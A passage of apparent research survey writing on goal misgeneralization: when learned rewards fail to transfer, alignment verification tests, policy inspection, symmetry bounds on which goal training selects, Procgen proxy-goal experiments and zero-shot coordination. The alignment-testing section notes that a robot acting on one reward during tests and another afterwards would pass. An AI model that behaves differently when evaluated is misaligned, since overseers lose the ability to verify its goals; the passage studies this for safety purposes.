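Skalse and colleagues proved that such failures can be arbitrarily bad. For any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any list *L* of values for the state-action pairs, there is a reward that differs from the true one only by successor redistribution in training, but whose expected value in the new environment is *L*(*s*, *a*) for every pair whose transition probabilities have changed.

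The proof solves two equations for each such pair. Let *x* be the reward on the path and *y* the reward in the flower bed. Training requires ½*x* + ½*y* = 1. At the new site, the expected reward is *y*, which can be anything as long as *x* = 2 − *y*. For example, *y* = −100 and *x* = 102 make the shortcut worth −100. Any two different probability distributions over the outcomes give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

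A small change in the probabilities has a large effect only if the rewards are extreme, so a designer who knows how large the rewards can be has some protection. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another changes an action's expected reward by at most 0.2.

The theorem applies to any data that can be computed from a Q-function, including the policies of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy experts. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of fragments, which determine the reward of every possible transition. A person who compares ending on the path with ending in the flower bed reveals which owner they are. Both kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the training environment, so a designer who considers only that environment has no reason to prefer the comparisons.

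No source of data helps much if the new environment contains states that the agent could never reach in training. Skalse and colleagues point out that the learned reward in those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

The proof relies on successor redistribution, so it fails if the reward can depend only on the current state and the action. Many researchers define rewards this way, often for convenience.

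The restriction removes the ambiguity by assuming that the owner does not care where the shortcut ends. If the owner does care, the learner still assigns the shortcut a reward of 1 and sends the robot into the flower bed. One can avoid this by adding states that record the outcome and attaching the rewards to them, but then the data must include those states.

Potential shaping can also cause a failure under this restriction. Suppose the robot makes one more move after the shortcut, the discount rate is 0.9, and the only true reward is 1 for taking the shortcut. Suppose also that the path has a potential of −10 and the flower bed has a potential of 10. Shaping adds 10 to every move from the path and subtracts 10 from every move from the flower bed. It also adds −9 to the shortcut if it ends on the path and 9 if it ends in the flower bed. A reward that ignores the next state can include only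 the average of the two, which is 0 in training. The shortcut is still worth 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 − ½ × 10) = 1 in training. At the new site, where it always ends in the flower bed, it is worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so the robot stays put.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows exactly when rewards of this restricted kind transfer. It considers experts whose policies are slightly random, in tasks that never end and may have safety limits. A learned reward is guaranteed to work after every small change in the transition probabilities, and under any safety limits, if and only if the data determine it up to an added constant. Demonstrations in one environment never determine the reward this well if it could be any function of state and action. They can do so if the reward is a combination of known features and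 no such combination can have the same effect as shaping or a penalty for breaking a safety limit. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition on the features in advance.

Safety limits are a separate source of ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, an expert chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, but may take the better one at most 75% of the time. The expert would take the better action 88% of the time without the limit, so it takes that action exactly 75% of the time, and would do the same if the action were worth 3 or 100. A learner that does not know about the limit infers a value of about 1.1, the smallest value that fits the expert's behavior. If somebody later lifts the limit, the learner's agent continues at 75%, while the expert would switch to 88%.

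### Learning from two environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve the ambiguity, because shaping that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment usually does in the other. Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that two environments can be enough to determine a state-action reward up to a constant, provided the transition probabilities satisfy a condition on the rank of a matrix. This result assumes the learner knows the experts' policies exactly.

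*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the result can fail when the policies are only approximately known. In its example, a good state has reward 1 and a bad state has reward 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, they have a tiny effect in one of the states. The two environments satisfy the rank condition. But the experts have almost no influence on what happens, so they act almost at random, as would experts who preferred the bad state. The reversed reward therefore fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly.

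In a third environment, an agent in the good state can choose whether to stay there. The paper's settings imply that an agent with the true reward stays about 66% of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward about 36%.

The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment leaves certain directions in the space of rewards undetermined, namely those that correspond to shaping. If two environments leave nearly the same directions undetermined, the angle θ between them is small, and the rewards that nearly fit both experts can lie far from the true one, just as two nearly parallel strips overlap over a long distance. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any other environment is at most

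ε̂ / (*c* sin²(θ/2)),

where *c* depends on the task. Reducing the angle from 90° to 10° makes this bound about 66 times larger.

In the accompanying experiment, two experts moved through a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then worked better in a south wind and in a windless grid where the researchers had shuffled the effects of the actions.

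A reward learned from one expert also works approximately in environments that are similar enough to the expert's. This agrees with the transfer theorem because here the set of possible rewards is bounded and the rewards do not depend on the next state. If they did, two environments would generally be too few, because an action with ten possible outcomes has ten unknown rewards and the expert's behaviour in each environment depends only on one average of them.

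These guarantees can be weak in practice because the constant *c* can be extremely small. In the usual model of a slightly random expert, *c* shrinks exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. When *c* is that small, the bound is useful only if the experts are almost perfectly optimal under the learned reward. The proofs also require experts who take every action at least occasionally, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain without that randomness.

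Fu and colleagues (2018) call a learned reward *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities in some collection. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this definition to study which training environments allow transfer when the true reward depends only on the state. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows why the choice of collection matters. It lets the learner choose where to request demonstrations and guarantees that the loss shrinks towards zero in the environments the learner can choose from, but in all others an error may remain that no amount of data can remove.

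### Behavioural tests

Tests also provide data about the goal, so the same argument applies to them. Suppose the delivery robot's owner tests it only where the shortcut is equally likely to end on the path or in the flower bed. A robot with the wrong reward would pass even a million trials. Scoring the outcomes with the owner's true reward doesn't help, because a robot with the right reward would behave the same way and get the same scores. To distinguish the two robots by their behaviour, a tester has to change the probabilities of where the shortcut ends.

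*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluated agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 environments that differed from those in training. Such tests can distinguish two goals only if the goals require different behaviour in at least one environment, and using many environments does not guarantee that.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for tests that come with a guarantee. They compare such a test to a driving test: a short list of questions that a person can put to any robot to find out whether its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward. They assume that the robot maximises some reward function, and that this function, like the person's, is a weighted sum of features known to both. The test is then built as follows:

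1. For each state, compare an action that is optimal for the person with one that is not, and calculate how much more of each feature the better action leads to on average.
2. Each comparison gives a list of differences **d**. The robot passes if its weights **w**′ satisfy **d** · **w**′ > 0 for every list.
3. Remove all comparisons that follow from the others.

The tester can read the robot's weights directly, calculate them from its rewards or value estimates, or ask the robot which of two courses of action it prefers. A robot can pass the test with a different reward from the person's, as long as that reward leads to the right behaviour. A reward of zero fails because the test requires a strict inequality.

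In one example, a robot has to cross an island to a goal. It gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to test the robot. The first checks that it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and the second that it prefers ordinary squares to water. In a driving simulation where the researchers had to infer a person's reward from answers, the best tests, one with only six questions, classified every candidate reward correctly when a computer program gave the answers in place of a person. A test from a pilot study with real human answers was 72% accurate.

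This guarantee covers only the environment for which the tester made the comparisons. The delivery task can be described with two features, "ends on the path" and "ends in the flower bed." In training, taking the shortcut instead of staying put adds ½ to each feature, so **d** = (½, ½). A robot with weights (11, −9) scores ½ × 11 − ½ × 9 = 1 and passes the first owner's test, even if the owner reads the weights directly. At the new site, **d** = (0, 1), so the same robot scores −9 and fails. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the tests for several environments when the tester knows in advance which ones matter.

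They also proved a much stronger result for a tester who can build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it. Testing the robot in just two environments is enough to cover all environments with the same states and rewards. They rescale the person's reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. If a state is worth 0.6, the robot should refuse a 55% chance of the best state in the first environment and accept a 65% chance in the second. A robot that chooses correctly in every state has a rescaled reward within 0.05 of the person's everywhere. With a discount rate of 0.9, its loss is at most 1 in any environment, on a scale where the highest possible return is 10. The delivery robot with the rewards 11 and −9 would fail because it would leave the flower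 bed for almost any gamble.

These results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the robot maximises one fixed reward function, which links its answers in the test to its behaviour everywhere else. A robot that acted on one reward during tests and another afterwards would pass. Brown and colleagues proved that, without any assumption about how the robot chooses its actions, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. For example, a robot that picks between a right and a wrong action at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 answers right in a 20-question test.

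The second assumption is that the person and the robot describe the world using the same features. Suppose the tester's features include cheese but not corners, and the robot has learned to value corners. If the cheese is in the corner in every question, the robot answers them all correctly. Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They defend it by noting that the features can be arbitrarily complex, that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's input and ask about the missing ones, and that an approximate test may still be useful. But a robot can notice a missing feature only if its existing features fail to explain something in the data, which doesn't happen when the cheese is always in the corner.

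### Reading the policy

A tester who can look inside a system may be able to find a problem before the system's behaviour goes wrong. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a case where this worked. The paper introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains an agent whose policy is a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a small grid world called DistShift, the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place.

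The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. This was enough to reach the corner where the goal was, and the researchers concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the intended task. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. Next, they retrained it with goals and lava in random positions. The new tree included recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the changed environments.

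The tree revealed the problem because it specifies an action for every view the agent could have, including views that never occurred in training. Reading it is like testing the agent on all of those views. This works only if the tree is the actual policy. A common alternative is to train a neural network and copy its behaviour into a tree, but the copies often performed much worse than the networks, so such a tree may represent a different policy from the one that was trained. Marton (2026) also emphasises that training the tree directly avoids this loss, in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same case study.

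SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, and nobody knows how to express the policy of a large neural network so compactly. Even in small tasks, making a policy readable can reduce its performance. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL's average score was −57, compared with 241 for a neural network.

A tester should inspect whatever will be carried over to the new environment. The wall-following agent kept its policy, so the policy was the right thing to inspect. If engineers instead take a learned reward to a new site and train a new policy there, inspecting the old policy is useless. In the delivery example, both rewards produce the policy "take the shortcut", so a tester can see the difference between 1 and −9 for the flower bed only by reading the rewards.

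### Whether internal labels have fixed meanings

SYMPOL's tree tests whether certain objects, such as lava, are at certain positions near the agent. The program that runs the grid world supplies these object types, so the agent could not have confused lava with the goal as the driving system confused pedestrians with red lights. A network that learns its own concepts from images could make this kind of mistake. We use the earlier results on relabelling to infer how far inspection can succeed with such a network.

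Someone who reads only the driving system's rule and the names of its outputs will not find the mistake, because the rule is correct and the designer chose the names. The internal arrangement of an ordinary neural network is even less constrained. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, does not change what the network computes, so a unit's meaning cannot be inferred from its position in the layer.

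However, an inspector can detect the swap by showing the driving system a photograph of a pedestrian on a road without a red light and recording which output responds. This works because renaming the outputs does not change which of them responds to the photograph. Supplying inputs with known content therefore resolves the ambiguity in the labels that remains when the inspector sees only the rules and the final decisions.

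Those inputs need to distinguish between the candidate meanings. If a unit in the mouse's network responds to every picture of cheese in a corner, it may represent cheese, corners or the combination. The inspector needs pictures of cheese elsewhere and of empty corners, just as a behavioural tester needs mazes with the cheese in other places. Inspection still has an advantage because showing a picture to a network is usually easier and safer than letting an agent act in a new environment.

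An inspector who finds a number that seems to represent the value of an outcome also has to check how the system uses it. Like the anti-rational tea drinker, an agent may store every value with the opposite sign and choose the lowest. An inspector who looked only at the numbers would then think the agent wants the opposite of what it pursues.

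## What selects one goal among equivalent ones during training

An inspector who finds that a driving system has exchanged pedestrians and red lights still doesn't know why it learned to do so. The specification fits the intended reading and the exchanged one equally well, so something else must have determined which one the system learned. It could be the network's random initial weights, its architecture, or the way training adjusts the weights.

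### Equal chances under an exact symmetry

Suppose a network learns to label digits from the rule that certain pairs add up to 3, and let σ be the exchange of the labels 1 and 2. The network has one output unit for each label. Swapping all the weights that lead into units 1 and 2 turns a network with weights θ into one with weights σθ, which outputs 2 wherever the first outputs 1, and the reverse. Designers usually draw the initial weights of a layer independently from the same distribution, so θ and σθ are equally likely starting points. It follows that training is equally likely to produce either reading:

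1. The two networks fit every training example equally well, because the exchange leaves the rule unchanged.
2. Training moves the weights in a direction that improves the fit. The direction for σθ is the direction for θ with the two sets of weights swapped.
3. Two runs that start at θ and σθ and use the same examples in the same order therefore remain mirror images of each other. If the first ends with the reading φ, the second ends with σ ∘ φ.
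4. The starting points are equally likely, so the results are too: P(φ) = P(σ ∘ φ).

If the orbit of the intended reading φ* has *m* members, all of them have the same probability, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Hence

P(φ*) ≤ 1/*m*.

In the four-digit example, the eight valid mappings form one orbit, so on average at most one run in eight will give every digit its right name. More training data of the same kind cannot improve these odds. Repeating the training and keeping the run with the lowest error cannot improve them either, because every mapping in the orbit has the same error.

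The probability can be lower than 1/*m*, because a run may fail, end in a blend of several readings, or reach a reading outside the orbit. For the rule "stop when there is a pedestrian or a red light", swapping the two outputs is a symmetry, so a network learns the intended reading at most half the time. The argument does not determine how often the network learns one of the other 25 mappings that fit.

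The argument also works for exchanges of inputs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, call a training algorithm *equivariant* under a group if transforming all the training inputs merely transforms the learned function to match, with the same probabilities. If the transformation leaves the training data as they were, the algorithm must produce a function and its transformed version equally often. They use the definition to prove limits on what networks can learn efficiently, and the bound on readings is an inference from it. Their examples show how much depends on the architecture:

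| Network trained by stochastic gradient descent | Input changes that training treats alike |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, with normally distributed initial weights | rotations |
| The same, with connections that skip layers | reordering the input values |
| Convolutional, with edges that wrap around | shifts of the image |
| Transformer without position information | reordering the words |

These are symmetries of the training process. A particular fully connected network may respond very differently to a picture and its rotated copy, even though training was equally likely to produce the rotated version of that network.

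Some designers go further and use an architecture in which every network respects the symmetry. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that this can discard useful evidence. If the measure of error also respects the symmetry, gradient descent on such a network gives the same result whether the training data favour one orientation or contain all orientations equally. For example, if the mouse whose cheese is always in the upper right corner had a network that treated all four quarter turns of the maze alike, training would proceed as if the cheese had been in each corner equally often, and "go to the upper right corner" would no longer fit. A designer who wanted the mouse to learn that goal could not teach it with this network.

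An ordinary image network has no symmetry that exchanges cheese with a corner, because it processes objects and positions differently. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner may earn the same rewards throughout training, but the network is not necessarily equally likely to learn each goal.

### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments on which goal wins, releasing them in 2021 and publishing them in 2022. They modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, and normally trained each agent from screen images on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With so many levels, an agent cannot succeed by memorizing routes. In each game, the researchers kept one regularity fixed during training and changed it in the test:

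| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin in a random place | ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | the goal is a yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
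| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The figure of 89% comes from 102 trials and leaves out those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

In the last game, only opening a chest earned a reward, so the training rewards did distinguish chests from keys. But each chest required a key, and keys were scarce, so an agent that focused on finding keys did well. In the test, the trained agent went after keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

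The agents behaved the same way across several random seeds. If a symmetry of the whole training process had related the coin to the right-hand end, about as many agents would have pursued the coin as the end, so something common to all runs must have favoured the end. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. They did not test these explanations separately.

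Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, which broke the tie between the goals, made agents miss it far less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level collected it more often in the test than they would have if it had been invisible, so they had not ignored it entirely.

It was harder to train agents to pursue the cheese instead of its usual corner. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and enlarged this region from one experiment to the next. The agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large. This is probably because a mouse that heads for the corner is already close to the cheese and loses little time, whereas an agent that runs past a coin loses the whole reward. If so, training data that distinguish two goals may not be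 enough to select the right one when pursuing the wrong one reduces the reward only slightly.

Different parts of a single agent can learn different goals. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the future reward. In 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall at the end was made permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, even though both had trained on the same rewards and shared most of their network. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

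### Colour channels and random seeds

The preference for the yellow gem looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined it with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They first found a weakness in the original experiment, where the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it. This made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. So they built a simpler 5 × 5 maze in which both objects stay visible. Training an agent there takes 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, which let them repeat each experiment 100 times, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the training levels.

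A digital picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line on a black background appears only in the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find the line in either one. A green line looks identical to the yellow training line in the green grid but doesn't appear in the red grid.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered their agents a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The symmetry argument predicts this, although they do not use it. Exchanging the red and green grids leaves a yellow line on black unchanged, and a network with independent initial weights treats the two grids alike. The symmetry is only approximate, because the walls and the mouse have colours too. Some agents that preferred the red line also navigated less well.

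A background that has nothing to do with the goal can break the symmetry and affect which goal agents learn. In mazes with the game's usual textures, most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Those textures are not equally bright in the red, green and blue channels, and the difference between red and green lines disappeared with plain grey backgrounds.

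Agents' preference for the green line over the red line accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so much of the apparent choice between colour and shape was an arbitrary choice between two colour grids. This explanation is incomplete, because one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to find a red line on black, which appears in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. These agents again split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

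Some results were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trained ten agents would probably never see such a case, and nobody can train a leading AI model hundreds of times to look for one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite a 2021 study by Sellam and colleagues in which language models that differed only in their random seeds also included outliers on a test of gender bias.

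### Where trained networks misread digits

The symmetry theory can also help predict where a trained network makes mistakes that training does not correct. Xu trained ten networks on the sums of two handwritten digits and ten on the products, then tested each on 2,000 new pairs of images. In this experiment, a shortcut is a single test pair for which the network gets a digit wrong but the answer right. The networks recognised both digits in about 97% of pairs, so they had not learned a systematically wrong reading.

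More than one pair of digits can produce each of 49 sums and products. Of these answers, only the product 0 has alternatives that componentwise symmetry does not explain, since any digit times 0 is 0. All 94 shortcuts occurred at the product 0, and none occurred at the other 48 answers in 34,800 tests.

The theory implies only that any shortcut at the 48 answers would be a renaming of the truth, which does not guarantee that these answers are safe. Twelve of them also remain ambiguous under typed symmetry, which cannot turn two equal digits into two different ones. For example, it does not connect 1 + 1 with 0 + 2, although both sum to 2. These twelve answers produced no shortcuts in 12,000 tests either, so ambiguity alone did not lead to errors.

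The formula that the network maximises when the product is 0 shows what is special about this answer:

P(0) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁(0))(1 − *p*₂(0)).

If the network is 99% sure that the first image is a 0, P(0) is at least 0.99 however it classifies the second. Raising *p*₂(0) from 0 to 0.5 increases P(0) only from 0.99 to 0.995. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to classify the second digit correctly. In 66 of the 94 shortcuts, the network recognised the zero and mistook the other digit for a different non-zero digit. In 26, it mistook the other digit for a second zero. In the remaining two, both digits were zeros and it misread one of them.

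To check that the cause was the absorbing element and not the appearance of a handwritten 0, Xu renamed the digits in the rule so that 7 took the role of 0. Ten new networks produced 33 shortcuts, all at the answer 7. When Xu used a separate network for each image, the errors remained concentrated at the product 0, with 101 shortcuts there. These networks also produced the only shortcut at a sum, reading 2 and 7 as 7 and 2.

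These locations follow largely from arithmetic. For most other answers, a network that misreads one digit must also misread the other in a matching way to keep the answer right. Xu confirmed this with a simulation that used each network's measured rate of confusing one digit with another but drew the errors for the two images independently. In it, 99.9% of the shortcuts occurred where the product was 0.

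However, the simulation produced 6.2 shortcuts per network, while the real networks averaged 9.4, and all ten exceeded their simulated rate. Xu suggests that training may have caused the excess, but cautions that the measurement does not establish this. A simpler explanation could be the choice of test images. The network classifies each image separately, so the neighbouring image cannot influence its answer, but all ten networks took the same 2,000 tests. If a few hard-to-read digits happened to stand next to a zero in those tests, every network would exceed its simulated rate. This would also fit the finding that giving networks the correct labels for a quarter of the training pairs that contained a zero did not reduce the errors.

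Xu's last experiment used CLE4EVR's matching rule but replaced the pictures with simulated, noisy measurements. The networks learned only from whether each pair of objects satisfied the rule. In 30,000 tests on matching pairs, 20 networks made 20,223 errors that still satisfied the rule, and a symmetry connected each of these errors to the correct answer. This was guaranteed because the rule's symmetries connect all twelve solutions, so the result checks Xu's calculations more than it tests the theory.

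The 1/*m* argument helps interpret the number of errors. The rule has 24 symmetries, so a network whose initial weights favour no name learns all the right names with a probability of at most 1/24. Adding digits has no such symmetry, and networks trained on that task learned the right names from the answers alone. The comparison is not exact, because Xu deliberately used enough noise to make errors frequent.

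### Agents that cooperate only with their own partners

Arbitrary choices are easy to observe in research on cooperation between agents, because two agents that choose differently both fail. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers succeed one time in ten. In *self-play*, where an agent trains with a copy of itself, the pair soon agrees on a lever and always earns the point. Pairs from separate training runs agree on different levers, and this difference cannot be detected from their perfect training scores.

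If one lever gives a reward of only 0.9, two strangers who choose among the other nine get 1/9 on average, or about 0.11, so both should pull the 0.9 lever. Self-play never finds this solution, because partners trained together can coordinate on a lever that gives 1. *Other-play*, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, does find it. It applies a random symmetry of the game to the partner's labels in each round of training, so a convention that depends on particular labels fails.

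They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. The five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 symmetries. For each method, the researchers trained twelve agents with different seeds and network designs:

| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
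|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The added task is to predict whether a card is playable. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run interpreted the same hint as "play your second card". Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when paired with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

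Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that several incompatible strategies can be equally good by other-play's standard, and suggested that this might explain the gap between 23.93 and 15.32. They showed that a tie-breaking rule shared by all designers solves the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it. But they concluded that the problem was badly posed, because the method was supposed to work without designers agreeing on an arbitrary rule in advance.

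Researchers have since found other ways to remove arbitrary conventions. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) widened the set of exchanges to those that preserve the average score, even if they change the game in other respects. Eleven of these exchanges gave better coordination in Hanabi than all 120 colour symmetries. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent that learned by self-play alone but scored about as well with separately trained copies as with its own partner.

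In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for acting randomly during training. They proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough reward leads every run to the same policy, whatever its initial weights, and that no symmetry of the game changes this policy. After training, the agents switched to their most probable actions. In Hanabi, separately trained agents then scored nearly perfectly together, better than with any earlier specialised method. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the amount of randomness needed to make all runs agree produced very poor play.

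The 1/*m* bound does not apply to these methods because they select a policy that is the only member of its orbit. This works for strangers choosing levers, who only need to agree, but it would not help a designer who wants one particular member of a larger orbit. A digit network trained in a similar way would give the labels 1 and 2 equal probability for every image of a 1, so it would never learn the intended reading.

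Agreement between seeds might not predict agreement between independent programmers' agents if the programmers implemented the same method differently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven versions of other-play in Yokai that differed in implementation details. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, and agents from the same version with different seeds averaged 4.89, so the details that were varied made no measurable difference.

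### Conventions in language models

Language models begin most tasks already trained on text, so they start out favoring one of two names over the other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects a symmetric choice. One player sees a cat or a dog and can signal by switching a light on or off. The other sees only the light and guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points if the guess is correct and lose 10 if it is wrong. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, but only if both players use the same one. The first player can also give up 5 points to show the animal directly, which guarantees a total of 5 and is the best plan for strangers.

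In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither convention was better and then chose "on means cat". Its partner, GPT-5.2, considered "on means dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong. Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently enough to succeed with a copy of itself, so its earlier training had apparently broken the tie. Other models were less consistent. Replacing "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", or translating the game into German, changed how often some of them signalled, although the payoffs stayed the same.

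GPT-5.2 showed the animal directly in about 75% of trials. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in about 5%, and it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Newer models are not reliably better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

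Wording can also lead different models to break a tie in the same way. In a small card game, programs written by different models nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, following the order in which people list them. Order doesn't settle how to match the cat and the dog with "on" and "off". Some programs matched the cat with "on", following the order "cat, dog" and "on, off", while others matched it with "off" because they treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1.

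A short written principle against arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe option consistently. It also made them too cautious in games where they could have established a convention while playing.

These experiments concern conventions that a model adopts while reading a prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about goals acquired in training. But they suggest that the 1/*m* argument's assumption of equal chances will rarely hold for a pretrained model. If an instruction has two equivalent readings, the model may favour the same one in every run, and a designer could mistake this consistency for evidence that the reading is the intended one.

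## Data that tells equivalent goals apart

If a model settles on the same reading in every run, further runs cannot show whether it is the intended one. The designer needs an observation whose result depends on which reading is correct. Suppose the existing data fit both the intended goal *g* and a rival σ*g*. A further observation *h* rules out the rival exactly when *h*(σ*g*) differs from *h*(*g*). New data can therefore narrow down an orbit only if they change under at least one symmetry that the earlier data did not rule out. The same test works for rivals that no symmetry produces, since it only compares the results for two candidates.

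### How many labels are enough

The simplest such observation is a label. A person looks at images of a 1 and says that the output *n*₁ should have the label 1, which gives the pin φ(*n*₁) = 1. Takemura and colleagues calculated how many of these answers a learner needs to find the intended mapping. Suppose there are *k* shortcuts and *r* labels, so that *k* + 1 mappings satisfy the constraints. Each answer has at most *r* possible values, so *q* answers can separate at most *r*^*q* mappings. The learner therefore needs at least

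⌈log*ᵣ*(*k* + 1)⌉

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up. It never needs more answers than there are *disputed* outputs, meaning outputs on which at least two valid mappings differ, because all valid mappings agree on the rest.

When shortcuts remain, Takemura and colleagues remove them with a greedy repair procedure:

1. Run the verification algorithm, and stop if it finds no shortcut.
2. Pick any shortcut it has found, and pick an output that this shortcut labels wrongly.
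3. Pin that output to its intended label and return to step 1.

Every round removes at least one shortcut and keeps the intended mapping, so the procedure ends after at most *k* rounds.

The example with four digits and two sums of 3 has eight valid one-to-one mappings and four disputed outputs, so it requires at least ⌈log₄ 8⌉ = 2 answers and at most 4. In the paper's demonstration, the algorithm first finds the shortcut (0, 2, 1, 3) and adds the pin φ(*n*₁) = 1, which forces φ(*n*₂) = 2. This leaves two of the eight mappings, the intended one and (3, 1, 2, 0). (The paper's introduction gives four remaining mappings, which is correct if several outputs may share a label.) The second pin, φ(*n*₀) = 0, leaves only the intended mapping.

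Pinning *n*₁ keeps only those of the eight symmetries that leave the label 1 in place, which form its stabilizer. The symmetries can move this label to any of four labels, so its stabilizer has 8 ÷ 4 = 2 members: doing nothing, and swapping 0 with 3. One pin is therefore not enough. The swap also leaves the label 2 in place, so asking about *n*₂ next would not rule it out, but asking about *n*₀ or *n*₃ would. In the modulo-3 example, the three rotations can move any label to any of three labels, so the stabilizer has 3 ÷ 3 = 1 member and a single pin is enough.

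The lower bound can be less than the number of pins needed. If ten labels are fully exchangeable, there are 10! = 3,628,800 mappings, and the bound is ⌈6.56⌉ = 7. But after eight pins the last two labels can still be swapped, so nine pins are needed. The bound is too low because it is calculated as if every answer had ten possible values, when the second answer has only nine, the third has eight, and so on.

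Alternatives without a common symmetry can take just as much data to remove. The rule "stop when there is a pedestrian or a red light" left a flexible network with 27 readings. Removing the wrong ones takes a label for each of three situations, because a label for one doesn't narrow the readings of the other two. A correctly labelled scene with only a pedestrian reduces the 27 to nine, adding one with only a red light reduces them to three, and adding one with both leaves one.

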